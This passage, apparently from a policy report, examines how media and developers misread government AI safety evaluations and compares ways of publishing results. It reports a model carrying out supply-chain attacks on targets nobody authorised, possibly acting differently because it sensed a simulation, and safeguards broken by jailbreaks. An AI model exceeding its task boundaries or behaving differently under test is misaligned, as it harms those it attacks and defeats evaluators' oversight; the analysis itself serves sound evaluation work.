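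OpenAI's response could also easily lead readers to think that the government had found a danger and the company had dealt with it. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, from the Turkish public broadcaster, reported the company as saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards. Those safeguards are relevant, but AISI ran its test with safeguards switched off, so the result gives no evidence of how well they work.

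Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre tried to prevent both mistakes. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, but he also noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. If he had made only the first point, he would have reassured some companies that had good reason to worry.

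Smaller errors are common too. AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber capability by four to seven months, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* used the low end. The title of AISI's September post on GPT-6 Astra included the words "in simulations", but Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) omitted them. That headline fits the runs after AISI rewrote its instructions to rule out other targets, in which the model completed such attacks only "occasionally". The article's 29.2% figure seems to come from the earlier runs. The article did report the main limitation, that the model might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

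### How low and high scores mislead

A low score on a dangerous ability can mislead readers, since the testers may not have drawn the ability out. Passing every one of a few test runs also proves little about rare behaviour. A model that does something harmful in 1% of runs has an 82% chance of getting through 20 test runs without doing it. Across a million uses in similar conditions, it would do it about 10,000 times. Help Net Security reported that GPT-5.5 completed no supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulations, which is good news but doesn't show that it never would.

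A model also looks safer when a report compares it with a worse one. Most readers of CAISI's first DeepSeek report will probably remember that the American models resisted a common jailbreak far better than DeepSeek's did, but forget that the comparison used only one jailbreaking technique.

Readers who see a high score are usually right that the model has the ability, but they may take the score as praise. Coverage of AISI's April report on GPT-5.5 shows how easily this happens. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* presented the report much like a sports result, while Digital Today, relaying a blockchain news site, wrote that AISI had "warned" of the model's ability to carry out cyber attacks. Both were describing the same scores. On the hardest set of tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%.

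Treating the score as praise is partly right, because a security company wants a model that is good at finding flaws. Developers use such scores to sell models. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a perfect score on ExploitBench and described it as good at "respecting task boundaries". Less than four weeks later, AISI published its finding that the model had attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack. The government's finding was useful to buyers because it concerned task boundaries, which OpenAI had advertised as a strength.

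A limit on a finding is harder to lose when it is in the same sentence as the finding. In April 2026 AISI concluded that Mythos Preview "can exploit systems with weak security posture", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. A journalist shortening that sentence would have to choose to cut the reference to weak security, but can leave out a caveat three paragraphs later without noticing.

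### Silence can reassure people too

A government can't stop people from treating its tests as safety certificates just by keeping the results secret, because people know that the tests take place. AISI and CAISI have both announced the rough scale of their testing. A customer who has seen alarming reports about some models may assume that the others passed.

Whether readers are wrong to take a published result as a safety certificate depends on how the government chooses which results to publish. Suppose it tests 100 models, 30 of which have weak safeguards, and publishes 20 reports.

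| How the government chooses its 20 reports | Weak models among the 80 with no report | Chance that an unreported model is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Only on weak models | 10 | 12.5% |
| Without regard to the result | 24 | 30% |
| Only on sound models, because developers of weak ones object | 30 | 37.5% |

When no result is published for a model, readers can take that as a good sign about the model in the first case and a bad sign in the third, but can infer nothing from it in the second. AISI and CAISI have not published a rule from which readers could work out which case applies.

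Developers can also turn a government test into a seal of approval by mentioning it without the findings, as OpenAI's system card for o1 did. When the institutes published their first joint report, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic welcomed the testing and called independent evaluation "critical", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The quoted remarks didn't mention that jailbreaks had led the model to give answers its safeguards should have prevented, but FedScoop could report this in the same article because the institutes had published the results.

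De Almeida and colleagues found that people who had seen a system with a certification label had less trust in a system without one. The researchers told participants that the second system "has not received a certification label", so the finding is about systems explicitly described as lacking a label. A list of approved models would probably make people doubt the rest, while a list of models with alarming results would make the rest look better.

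The argument that readers may also take silence as a pass is persuasive, but it justifies more than publishing a few reports. A testing body could list every released model it has tested, the areas it covered and whether it has published the results. Readers would still not know the unpublished findings, but they could stop treating a missing report as a pass.

### Choosing a form that is hard to misread

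The same finding can look like a certificate or a warning depending on how it is presented. Suppose testers spend 20 hours on a model and break its safeguards after seven, compared with ten minutes for the previous model. A report that the safeguards failed could look like a warning, while a report that they lasted much longer than the previous model's could look like a certificate.

| Form | What the government might publish | What a hurried reader might conclude |
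|---|---|---|
| Grade | "Safeguards: B" | The model is fairly safe |
| Threshold | "Passed: withstood experts for more than five hours" | The model is safe |
| Comparison | "Took seven hours to break, against ten minutes for the previous model" | The model is much safer than it was |
| List of failures | "After seven hours, testers got round the safeguards for every kind of harmful request they tried" | The model can be broken |

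A grade most resembles the labels in the experiments, so it is the most likely to make readers trust a model beyond what was tested. It is also the easiest for ordinary buyers to use. Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about AI labels for *Bridging the Communication Gap* and found the same trade-off between simplicity and complexity. A grade might suit a product with a few well-understood risks, but testers can't yet average a model's biology, cyber and safeguard results into a meaningful letter.

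A threshold has the problem that Dexia exposed in 2011, when people remembered the pass and forgot the figures. It also implies that testers agree on where to set it. AISI's methods differ from those of its counterparts abroad, and Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that some people therefore think such tests can't justify calling a model safe or unsafe. A threshold could still serve as an alarm. Crossing it would mean that a model needs extra protection, but readers could conclude nothing from a model staying below it. That is harder to explain than a pass mark, and the public would probably treat it as one anyway.

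AISI usually compares a model with earlier ones. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked unauthorised targets "more frequently than previous OpenAI models", which readers are unlikely to take as a safety certificate. But when safeguards improve, a comparison sounds reassuring, as the "40-fold improvement" did, even if every model still fails. Comparisons should therefore be published alongside the current model's absolute results.

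A list of failures is the hardest kind of result to mistake for approval, unless it is empty. "No failures found" reads almost like a certificate, so testers have to describe their search alongside the result, for example "three experts found no way round the safeguards in 20 hours, and did not test languages other than English". Lists of failures also make tested models look worse than untested ones, which gives developers another reason to avoid voluntary tests. Publishing a list of every model tested would reduce that disadvantage only among developers who take part.

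The experiments suggest that stating the limit within the finding itself would help more than adding a disclaimer to any of these forms. A government could check this before settling on a format by showing randomly chosen readers different versions of a real result and asking whether they would let the model handle something the testers never examined, such as patients' records. Detecting an effect as small as 0.11 standard deviations would take about 1,300 readers for each version, which would cost little compared with building a simulated network.
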